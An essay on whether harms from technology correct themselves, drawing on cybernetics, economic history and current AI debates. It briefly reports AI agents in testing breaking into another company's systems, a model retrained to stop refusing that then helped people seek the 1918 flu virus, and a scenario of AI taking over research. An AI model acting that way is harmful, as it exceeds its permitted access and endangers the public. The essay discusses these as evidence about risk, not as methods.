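# Do the Problems Technology Creates Correct Themselves, and Will Those of AI?

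## What self-correction through feedback means

New technologies solve some problems and create others. Self-correction is the idea that the problems they create tend to bring about their own remedy. A technology does harm, people or markets react, and the reaction reduces the harm. People disagree about how reliably this has happened in the past and whether it will happen with artificial intelligence (AI). This disagreement began when little AI existed.

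In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether people could make "the required adjustments with the necessary speed". He had done pioneering work on computers and nuclear weapons, and was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. *Fortune* magazine had commissioned the essay for its series "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980", and The Free Press describes it as the only contribution that was not cheerful.

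Industrial technology had strained societies since the mid-eighteenth century, and they had mostly absorbed the strain. Von Neumann thought they had managed this because they had room to expand. Cheaper energy, finer control and faster communication reinforced one another. People mostly used them to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities and hardly change. Firms, states and armies therefore spread over larger areas, and new territory and larger political unions absorbed the tensions that the technology had produced.

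Growth of that kind stops once it covers the globe, and he thought it nearly had. His clearest evidence was military. By 1940 the larger countries of continental Western Europe had become too small to stand as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major reverse without collapsing. With nuclear weapons, even a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He expected the atmosphere to present the same limit. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and he expected people to control the climate deliberately within a few decades, with effects that no border could contain.

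He thought banning the dangerous technologies would not help, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate them for long. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement by an authority so powerful that its existence would mean the world had already solved its political problems. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He still had some hope, because the human species had faced similar tests before and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through ...".

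He called this the most hopeful answer, which is weaker than a forecast, and the evidence for it is thin. People passed the earlier tests while they still had room to expand, and his whole argument was that the room had run out. Any species that can look back on such tests has survived them, so the record would look the same whether it survived through a special ability or good luck. The phrase about trouble also leaves open how much harm people would suffer, since a society can come through and still lose a great many people.

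### Feedback

Feedback is the effect of a system's output on its own later behaviour. In a house with a thermostat, the furnace heats the air, and the air's temperature then switches the furnace off when it rises above the setting and on when it falls below. This is negative feedback, which pushes a quantity back toward a level. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a fire's heat ignites more fuel. On early long-distance telephone lines, amplifiers with ageing parts likewise compounded any small deviation until the error overwhelmed the system. *Heron's regulator, Drebbel's thermostat, and Watt's governor* describes how an engineer at Bell Laboratories fixed this by adding a negative feedback loop that held the signal steady. Negative feedback is therefore usually desirable, despite its name, and to claim that technology corrects itself is to claim that negative feedback acts on the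 harm it causes.

In *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) extended the idea from machines to living things. When a person reaches for a cigarette, the nervous system acts like a thermostat, continually measuring how much of the movement remains and adjusting the muscles. Some patients with an injured cerebellum overshoot, swing back and overshoot again until the hand is useless. A badly designed thermostat makes the temperature of a house swing in a similar way. Negative feedback therefore gives a steady result only if the correction has the right size and timing. Wiener paid particular attention to homeostasis, the set of feedbacks that keep a body's temperature, blood chemistry and defences against infection within the narrow limits needed for life.

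Wiener found much less homeostasis in societies. Small, close-knit communities regulate themselves fairly well, he thought, because people who must go on living together can make a troublesome neighbour feel their disapproval. In large societies, the powerful can use wealth, privacy and libel law to escape that pressure. Wiener considered control of the press and broadcasting the worst obstacle, because it gives people with an interest in the outcome power over the channels that should carry news of harm. He also rejected the belief that free competition is homeostatic. In a game with many players, he argued, coalitions keep forming and breaking up through betrayal, so the game never settles. He based that argument on the theory of games and a brief look at booms and busts. He admitted that the theory's perfectly clever and ruthless player is an abstraction, and he offered no measurements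 of how real markets respond to a disturbance. His argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that societies are homeostatic, but it does not prove that they lack homeostasis.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) discussed systems such as brains and societies, which are so complex that an investigator can treat them only statistically. He called a system "very large" if a particular observer, with particular resources, could not completely observe, control or predict it. He also noted that some parts of a system do not react until a disturbance passes a threshold. One of his examples is the damage a citizen will put up with before going to law. Below the threshold, the parts are in effect disconnected, and a disturbance in one does not reach the others. A widespread harm can therefore prompt no reaction if each victim's share of it is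 small enough.

### The corrective loop

To correct harm from a technology, feedback has to pass through five steps, which make up the corrective loop: the harm occurs, someone detects it, someone traces it to its cause, the finding prompts a response, and the response reduces the harm. In an invented example, a company sells hospitals a new floor polish that turns slippery when damp.

1. The harm occurs: patients slip and fall. Suppose instead that the polish grips well but gives off a vapour that ruins lungs after thirty years. For thirty years there is no injury for anyone to react to, and hospitals go on buying the polish.
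2. Someone detects it. Nurses write down the falls, and the total is higher than last year's. If the hospital records only falls that break a bone, most of the harm leaves no trace.
3. Someone traces it to its cause. A ward manager compares wards with the old polish and wards with the new. If the hospital blames the patients' slippers, it buys better slippers and the patients keep falling.
4. The finding prompts a response. The hospital complains and the manufacturer changes the formula. But perhaps the purchasing office likes the low price and the patients bear the cost of the falls. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to the transaction that causes it. Everyone may know the cause and nobody with the power to act has a reason to.
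5. The response reduces the harm. The new formula grips and falls decline. If the new formula is just as slippery when damp, the hospital has gone through all the motions of correction and the patients are no safer.

The last step is easy to take for granted because announcing a remedy seems to settle the problem. In Wiener's example, a railway signalman pulls a lever, but snow may have bent the signal arm or frost may have jammed the switch, so each device sends its actual position back to the signal tower. Without that message, he knows only what he ordered. Similarly, a hospital that stops counting falls on the day the new polish arrives won't know whether the polish worked.

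A loop like this can fail often even when each step is fairly reliable. If each of the four steps after the harm succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the whole loop would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time. But a failed attempt need not be final, because patients keep falling, the evidence accumulates, and the hospital can try again.

Even when the feedback loop works well, correction from harm can begin only after some harm has occurred. The loop reduces later falls, but it can't help a patient who has already died from one. The response delay is the time between the start of a harm and the first response that reduces it. Its length matters most when the harm is irreversible, meaning that no later response can undo it. In the extreme case, the harm destroys the people or institutions that would have responded, so the loop can't repeat.

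### Three processes under one name

People use "self-correction" for quite different processes, which causes some of the disagreement about technology. One is automatic adjustment, which nobody has to intend. When a crop fails, the price of grain rises, buyers use less of it and farmers elsewhere plant more. When a virus enters the body, the immune system produces cells that attack it. Wiener observed that the body's homeostatic feedbacks are slower than those that guide movement, and that the body can tolerate this because few changes in its internal state do lasting damage in a fraction of a second. Slow automatic adjustment can be good enough if the harm also develops slowly.

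A product recall or a safety law is a deliberate institutional response. This kind of feedback depends on people, who can misread the evidence, quarrel over it or decline to act. But they can also compensate the injured or forbid a product outright, which prices cannot do.

Anticipatory correction is action taken on a forecast of harm, before the harm occurs. In another of Wiener's examples, a duck hunter aims at the place where the bird will be. Acting on a forecast spares the first victims, but only if the forecast is right, and von Neumann thought that most contemporary first guesses about the social effects of new technology were wrong. A halfway course is to get real feedback from tests too small to do serious harm. A driver on an icy road gives the steering wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to cause a skid but enough to reveal how slippery the surface is. A small, reversible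 trial of a new product works the same way, as long as the product behaves in wide use as it did in the trial. Wiener's comparable condition for the driver's method was that the way a system responds to rapid test signals must be a good indication of how it responds to slower ones.

Ashby distrusted the prefix "self" altogether. The web page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* describes a 1962 paper in which he claimed that there is really no such thing as self-organization. A less severe view is that whether the prefix fits depends on where one draws the edge of the system. It fits automatic adjustment, since the harm and the correction run through the same mechanism and nobody needs to take charge. It fits an institutional response only if the system is society as a whole, including courts, inspectors and campaigners, since it would be odd to say that the floor polish corrected itself. It does not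 fit anticipatory correction, because people are acting on a prediction and the harm has not yet happened.

The distinction matters because people can reasonably leave a problem alone if it will correct itself automatically, but not if the correction depends on somebody gathering evidence, suing, legislating and checking the result. Someone who cites a successful law as proof that problems solve themselves confuses the two meanings.

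### Four fates of a feared problem

Settling the matter from history requires counting past fears and sorting them by four possible outcomes. The problem may never have been real, as when people feared that the polish caused cancer and it did not. People may have corrected it, meaning that something they did reduced the harm, whether they acted after the first injuries or before them. They may have tolerated it, as when a hospital accepts some extra falls because the polish also kills bacteria. Or the problem may persist, with the harm continuing while people look for a remedy that works.

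Newspapers stop writing about a fear that was baseless, a harm that has gone and a harm that everyone has got used to, so a lack of coverage doesn't show which of these three fates a problem met. Official action doesn't tell them apart either. Von Neumann saw no guarantee that a real danger governs human conduct any better than a convincing appearance of danger does, so people may pass many laws against a danger that doesn't exist.

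Counting problems that were never real as problems that people corrected distorts the debate more than any other mistake. In an invented list of twenty feared problems, eight were never real, four were corrected, three were tolerated and five persist. People therefore corrected four of the twelve real problems, or one in three. Someone who also counts the eight false alarms as corrections gets twelve out of twenty, or 60 per cent. The false alarms are evidence about the people who raised them, but not about how well the corrective loop works, because it had nothing to correct.

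It is just as tempting to make the opposite mistake and count a successful warning as a false alarm. If people act on a warning in time, the harm never appears, and the warning afterwards looks unfounded. Correction then seems unnecessary, and a society that believes this may dismantle the inspections that prevented the harm. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what would have happened without the response, which is often hard to establish and sometimes impossible. A list of feared problems also leaves out the harms that nobody feared until they happened.

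Writers on this record, and on what AI might add to it, fall roughly into four camps. Some hold that societies routinely solve the problems technology creates, and that people who predict otherwise underestimate human ingenuity. Others think correction happens only under certain conditions, such as when the harm is visible and institutions are able to act on it. A more pessimistic group argues that fixes tend to come too late or create new problems. A fourth group fears that AI could prevent correction, by acting faster than people can respond or by weakening their ability to respond.

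## The view that societies routinely solve the problems technology creates

The American economist Julian Simon made the best-known argument for the optimistic view in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He argued that as population and incomes grow, some resource becomes scarcer and its price rises. The higher price rewards anyone who finds more of it, uses less of it or invents a substitute. Many will try and fail at their own expense, but in a free society somebody eventually succeeds. Simon added that the solution often leaves people better off than if the shortage had never happened. When wood grew scarce in England, people turned to coal, which later powered the steam engine. The "ultimate resource" of the title is people, because they come up with the ideas that solve these problems.

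In 1980 Simon bet money on this against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust resources. Ehrlich chose $1,000 worth of five metals, and the loser would pay the change in their inflation-adjusted price over ten years. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. But economists who later reran the bet for other starting years since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. Metals are also an easy case for Simon because, unlike clean air, they have owners and market prices. For pollution he argued instead that richer societies demand cleaner surroundings and can afford them. Economists later drew this as the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow.

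The British physicist David Deutsch made a more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that people could bring about any physical change they wanted, such as removing a pollutant from the air, if they knew how, unless a law of nature forbids it. If something always blocked the change no matter what people knew, that regularity would itself be a law of nature. He concluded that any problem can be solved with enough knowledge unless physics rules out the solution. He expected solutions to keep creating new problems, and he didn't think success was guaranteed. But he opposed a general policy of precaution, because people can't forbid a danger they haven't foreseen, and a society that has slowed the growth of its knowledge will be worse at dealing with the danger when it comes.

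In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky turned the same thought into advice for regulators. He called the demand that a technology be proved safe before anyone tries it "trial without error". He thought this demand makes people less safe, because they learn what is safe largely by trying things, and because the same technology usually brings both harm and benefit. A vaccine may injure a few recipients and protect many more, so a regulator who withholds it until it can injure nobody leaves everyone exposed to the disease. Wildavsky accepted prevention for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent. For unpredictable dangers, he preferred resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep functioning. He also held that wealth makes people safer, an idea that economists have since built into models in which economic growth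 increases safety.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-created the first widely used web browser, applied the view to AI in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He reasoned, according to EconTalk's *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World*, that being better able to understand and generate knowledge improves outcomes in every human activity. AI adds to that ability, so it should help with almost any problem. He replied to people worried about criminals using AI that the law already forbids most of what criminals might do with it, and that defenders can use it too. In a conversation with his business partner, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argued for letting the free market decide AI's future. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, he went further and claimed that more technology can solve any material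 problem, including those technology has caused. He named Simon, Deutsch and von Neumann among the patron saints of techno-optimism, though von Neumann had been much less sure of the view.

### The shared argument

These writers emphasise different things, but their work supports a common argument:

1. When a technology does harm, the harm raises the reward for reducing it.
2. With enough knowledge, people can reduce any harm unless a law of nature prevents it.
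3. People gain that knowledge mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes.
4. They gain it, and act on it, before the harm becomes irreversible.
5. Their solution does less damage than the original problem.
6. Restricting a technology in advance usually costs more, in lost knowledge and lost benefits, than the harm it prevents.

If all six hold, societies will usually solve the problems technology creates, and they should usually let new technologies go ahead.

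Five of these claims are empirical and could be true of one technology but false of another. The exception, the claim about physical law, is close to a truth of logic and would hold even in a universe where every civilisation destroyed itself. It therefore can't support a forecast without the other claims, especially the one about timing.

A problem can be soluble long before anyone solves it. No law of nature ruled out a smallpox vaccine, yet people died of the disease for many centuries before Edward Jenner tested one in 1796. Deutsch would answer that delay is a reason to produce knowledge faster. That is a fair answer when the harm does not depend on the research, as with smallpox. It is weaker when the same research produces both the remedy and the harm, because faster research then makes both arrive sooner. Wildavsky's method has a similar limit, since people can learn from an error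 only if enough of them survive it.

### AI as normal technology

Any optimistic account of AI therefore has to explain why people will have time to respond. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the most detailed explanation. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, which they also call normal technologies, but they expect its large economic and social effects to take decades.

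Their reason is that a new technology passes through separate stages, each at its own pace. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through society, as individuals adopt them and organisations, laws and habits adapt. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

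In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, listed what slows each stage:

- **Invention:** researchers herd around popular ideas.
- **Innovation:** a model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.
- **Adoption:** users take time to learn.
- **Adaptation:** firms have to reorganise. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it.

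Narayanan also noted that while 40 per cent of American adults might be using generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

Safety concerns slow adoption further when mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars improved through repeated rounds of driving and gathering data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand each round very fast.

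If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about these delays, people have many chances to step in. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) states the core causal claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Society can therefore worry less about how fast the models improve and concentrate on how people use them.

### Resilience instead of prevention

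Many people who fear AI want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or to keep powerful models in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual definition of superintelligence is incoherent and that drastic measures against it would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society resilient.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) set out the reasons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government restrictions. They compared such restrictions with the control of nuclear weapons, which works to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimated that widely available models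 trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would have to control which models anyone may publish, and keep tightening that control. Society would also be relying on that control alone. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, the control would fail and society would have no other defences prepared.

They cited computer security as evidence that resilience works. The internet let worms spread between machines and cause billions of dollars in damage. In response, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and patched their software faster, without anyone restricting access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than people can had been freely available for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense. The equivalent for AI-assisted biological attacks would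 be to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

This history supports Kapoor and Narayanan only in part, as they partly admit. For a time, fifteen-year-olds could take down leading websites, and they think it plausible that government action would have reduced the damage. They also call government efforts on resilience so far "underwhelming", although Narayanan's slides had judged society "on track" to handle catastrophic risks. They promise much less than Simon did. They think societies can solve these problems through ordinary policy if they do the work, and they say plainly that the United States is bad at it.

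*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out where such effort could go. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and how widely they have spread. They think it will become more necessary as AI gets cheaper to build. In 2020, the computing needed to train the language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

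They distinguish three places to intervene. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords.

- **Avoid:** make the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. The company hides its staff's contact details, and the state threatens punishment.
- **Defend:** let the attempt happen but make it fail. The company trains staff to spot such emails and lets very few people open sensitive files.
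- **Remedy:** limit the damage after the attempt succeeds. The company has planted false documents among the real ones, so whoever buys the stolen files can't trust them.

The same scheme covers elections. A government might criminalise interference, help voters recognise fabricated videos and, in an extreme case, rerun the vote.

Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as an aid to brainstorming and don't claim that any of these measures would work. They also say that adaptation usually needs deliberate effort. British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people walked more carefully. Remedies are the weakest of the three when the harm is irreversible. For a cyberattack that kills people by shutting down a power grid, their list includes compensation, spare capacity and rapid repair, but most of the protection has to come from avoidance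 and defence, which somebody has to put in place before the attack.

### Critics, replies and the figures from 2026

The sharpest criticism of *AI as Normal Technology* came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon reach superintelligence. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at cautious institutions, when the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may have ignored complex prediction tools, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The paper adds that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company faces few of the barriers that slow a hospital, and it can use each model to help build the next, a loop that might move faster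 than everything else.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that a technology can be deployed without being widely used. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. They also cited a survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. This survey is hard to compare with the figure for "clinical decisions", which cover much more than second opinions on a diagnosis. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

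On AI that improves itself, they replied that better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system, such as the need to test things in the real world. In a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

The two sides later agreed on a rough test. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that if anyone builds and deploys it within the next decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. But this test could show that the view had failed only after strong AGI was deployed, when an unprepared society might have little time left to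 act.

Adoption in 2026 has already given reason to doubt the claim that diffusion is slow. In a February blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes many steps to pursue a goal. By June, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) themselves described adoption in software engineering as "exceptionally rapid" in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

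They argued that the effects of AI were still slow. Across 100,000 developers, agents increased lines of code eightfold, but software releases rose only 30 per cent. They explained that engineers decide what to build, write it, then check it and take responsibility for it, and that AI has shortened the writing but left the rest mostly to people. They also pointed to New York, where employers must disclose whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. In the first full year, none of the more than 160 companies that filed notices ticked the box for AI, and by late May 2026 only one company had.

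This is good evidence that fast adoption need not bring fast economic change. But it places the delay somewhere other than individual learning, which was supposed to be one of the things that slowed change and barely did so in software. Other professions may well change more slowly, since software has few regulatory barriers, but software is the field in which AI companies do their own work.

The slow pace of economic change is less reassuring for the correction of harm than for jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do damage without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Schools and hospitals must go through that process to defend themselves, so slow diffusion may delay the defence more than the attack. Harm can also come before deployment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face,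 which is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise only when people deploy AI.

### The argument from past panics

A simpler argument for optimism is that people have always feared new technology and have always been wrong. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* draws nine examples from *Techlashed*, an interactive timeline of technology panics by Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. Each caused dread and then became part of ordinary life, so the article concludes that AI probably will too. Maynard's timeline doesn't commit him to that conclusion.

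If all nine fears were baseless, they were false alarms, not examples of problems being corrected. They would still be a reason to doubt people who raise alarms, but a weaker one than it seems. According to the article, people dread *every* transformative technology when it arrives. If so, they dread the harmful ones as well as the harmless ones, and their dread of AI is no evidence either way. Estimating the odds of serious harm would require a list of all important technologies, including those that caused it. A list of famous panics leaves out asbestos, for example, which came into wide use without a panic.

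Some of the nine fears also had a basis. "Bicycle face", a disfigurement that cyclists supposedly risked in the 1890s, never existed, but the Kodak camera did let strangers photograph people without their consent. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis cited instant photography when they argued for a legal right to privacy, and in 1903 New York banned advertisers from using a person's picture without permission. This correction was partial, and lawyers and legislators had to make it. The printing press fits the article's story even less well. The article counts the Reformation among the good things that followed, but the religious wars that came with it killed millions of people. For social media, the article's evidence is that "here we all are", which shows only that people have survived.

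The article's best evidence concerns jobs. Cash machines were expected to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose for decades. The market adjusted to a real disruption without anyone planning it, much as Simon would have predicted. It would help to know how often that happens, and the article admits that such changes hurt the workers caught up in them.

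Some who call the fear of AI a panic do not dismiss every concern. Marc Andreessen wanted people to stop "freaking out" about AI, but he granted in his essay that a moral panic can grow from a legitimate concern (Guzman 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'*). Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who earned one of the field's first doctorates, called the idea of AI wiping out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense", but he still wanted public attention for nearer and more obvious risks (Lehmann 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). Both men allow that people can have both foolish and sound fears about the same technology, so each fear needs its own evidence.

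Past false alarms are also a poor guide when a danger can grow quickly. The AI Futures Project recalls the economist Tyler Cowen's column of 3 March 2020, which contrasted two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan. "Base-raters" noted that very bad scenarios seldom come true and that the world usually changes slowly. Base-raters are right most of the time, and Cowen wasn't sure which side to believe. Eight days later the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The critics admit that they picked a case that suits them and could have picked the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. But a base-rater would have given the same reassurance both times, and in 2020 the people who accepted it lost weeks they could have used to prepare.

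## The view that correction happens only under certain conditions

A second group of writers tries to explain why societies have corrected some harms and not others. Knowing this would make a new danger easier to judge. These writers agree with the optimists that correction often happens, but they think it depends on who suffers the harm, how clearly those people can see it, and whether they have the power to make those causing it stop.

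### The safety loop

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes a "safety loop", in which harm from a technology leads people to make it safer. The simplest version works through the market. When a product injures its buyers, other buyers stay away, and the maker or a competitor has to sell something safer, as aircraft makers did after crashes ended sales of the first jet airliner, the Comet. Companies often act before anyone is hurt, because they can predict that they would lose sales if, for example, their toasters electrocuted people. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly fifty in fifty years.

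The market does this well when the harm falls on the buyer, soon, and in a form the buyer can recognise. Nielsen expects it to do badly when the harm:

- falls on people outside the transaction, as when a factory pollutes a river
- takes many years to appear, as with asbestos
- is hard to see or measure
- is spread thinly over many people, or damages something nobody owns, such as the atmosphere
- damages norms or values, such as respect for privacy.

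Economists tend to call all of these externalities, but Nielsen thinks that is too simple. Added sugar, for example, harms the person who buys it, but so slowly that the buyer can't learn of the harm from any single purchase.

Even in aviation, the market supplies the safety customers want, which can be less than engineers know how to provide. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what he would change if he could change anything. He said he would turn the passenger seats to face the rear, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't do it because passengers hate it. Nielsen, though, takes this as a sign of how strongly the aviation market demands safety.

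### Closing the loop without the market

Nielsen calls safety "non-market" when companies have no short-term commercial reason to supply it. Many car companies, for example, long opposed seat-belt laws. Where customers will not punish a harm, somebody has to create another way to detect it and penalize whoever is responsible. Nielsen counts the US Clean Air Act, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the agreements that phased out CFCs (refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer) among humanity's greatest achievements because they did this.

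A tax can also correct a problem. If a factory's smoke does $50 of damage for every tonne, a tax of $50 a tonne makes the owner treat the damage as a cost of production. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. The right rate is hard to set. Nielsen notes that the Obama administration put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50, the Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at over $200. He thinks a tax on the danger from AI would be even harder to set, because a system that looks safe may have dangerous abilities nobody has found. He suggests starting with narrow versions, such as a tax on security vulnerabilities.

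Some harms call for changes to the technology's surroundings. Fire safety, for example, comes from builders using fire-resistant materials, inspectors enforcing codes, and alarms alerting fire brigades, not from redesigning matches. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, according to a study Nielsen cites.

Nielsen thinks the successes show that people respond better the worse they expect the threat to be. If so, correction depends on people agreeing about the danger, and a company that profits from the harm can delay correction by spreading doubt. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, writing in Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, agrees that there is "nothing automatic about these fixes". Whoever causes the harm usually has no reason to pay for the remedy, so regulators or courts have to compel them. He adds that one country can remove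 lead from its own petrol, but countries have to cooperate to fix a harm that spreads over the whole planet. Even so, Mokyr thinks fixes have worked more often than not, and he wants more technology as well as better institutions.

### The safety that AI companies sell

AI companies put a lot of effort into safety, and Nielsen thinks most of that work helps them sell their products. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned from Twitter users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Customers don't want a chatbot like that, and Nielsen argues that the failure gave later companies a reason to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind the raters prefer. Like Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, this method makes a model more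 useful to customers and less likely to embarrass its maker.

These methods don't protect people from an altered copy of a model. Nielsen describes an experiment in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked participants to use a language model to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary model usually refused to help. The researchers spent a few hundred dollars retraining a version to stop refusing, and it gave some participants nearly all the key information. Nielsen grants that they could have found it in other ways, perhaps with more time and trouble. But the ordinary model's customers had no complaint, so its maker had no market incentive to prevent the alteration.

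Nielsen expects good intentions to make little difference because the companies that grow fastest will dominate. He expects safety work to expand where it helps growth and shrink where it slows it. He also thinks that making AI pleasant to use speeds up its development and so hastens dangers that no customer sees.

Nielsen argues from incentives and has no measurements of how companies divide their safety budgets. The line between the two kinds of safety can also move. If courts made developers pay for what altered copies of their models did, developers would have a commercial reason to prevent alteration. His claim therefore applies to companies under present law, and he wants governments to change the incentives.

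### Society against the market

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi explained why such laws appear. He argued that a market economy treats labour and land as goods for sale, although nobody produced them for that purpose. Labour is people's own activity, and land is the natural world they live in. If prices alone decide what happens to them, people starve when wages fall and owners strip the land when that is profitable. Polanyi held that society therefore protects itself. As markets spread through nineteenth-century Europe, so did factory laws, public health rules, trade unions and tariffs. He called this pair of trends the "double movement".

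Polanyi noticed that governments with opposite politics, such as liberal Britain and Bismarck's Germany, passed similar protections. He inferred that the damage from markets had provoked them, which makes the double movement a form of negative feedback. But he did not think it reliably restored balance. Protection also interfered with the market, and he blamed the resulting deadlock for the rise of fascism in the 1930s. His theory predicts that people will resist harm from markets, but not how long they will take or whether their response will be better than the harm.

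The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on power. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they reject the common assumption that workers automatically gain when technology raises output. Suppose a workshop employs a hundred weavers, each making one roll of cloth a day. The owner buys machines that let twenty people make two hundred rolls. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but the owner has no use for a twenty-first worker, and eighty weavers are looking for jobs. Wages rise only if the technology also creates new tasks that employers need people for, and if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. After reviewing a thousand years of history, they conclude that elites kept most of the gains until organised workers and citizens forced them to share.

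### Wages in industrial Britain

Their best-known case is the British industrial revolution. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, which allows for changes in prices, rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as it was ending. His estimates of annual growth show when the change came:

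| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

These figures fit Acemoglu and Johnson's story, but Allen explains them without mentioning organised workers. The new machines required capital, as did housing and cities for the people who worked them. Capital was scarce and labour could not easily replace it, so the owners of capital earned more. The return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits meant more investment. After some decades there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with output, which is why Allen calls the rise in inequality "self-extinguishing".

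He tested this in a mathematical model of the economy, which he set up using the shares of income that went to workers, landlords and capitalists in 1770 and 1860. The model correctly reproduced the timing of the changes in between. This is good evidence that investment could have ended the pause, but the model leaves out bargaining, so it doesn't prove that bargaining played no part.

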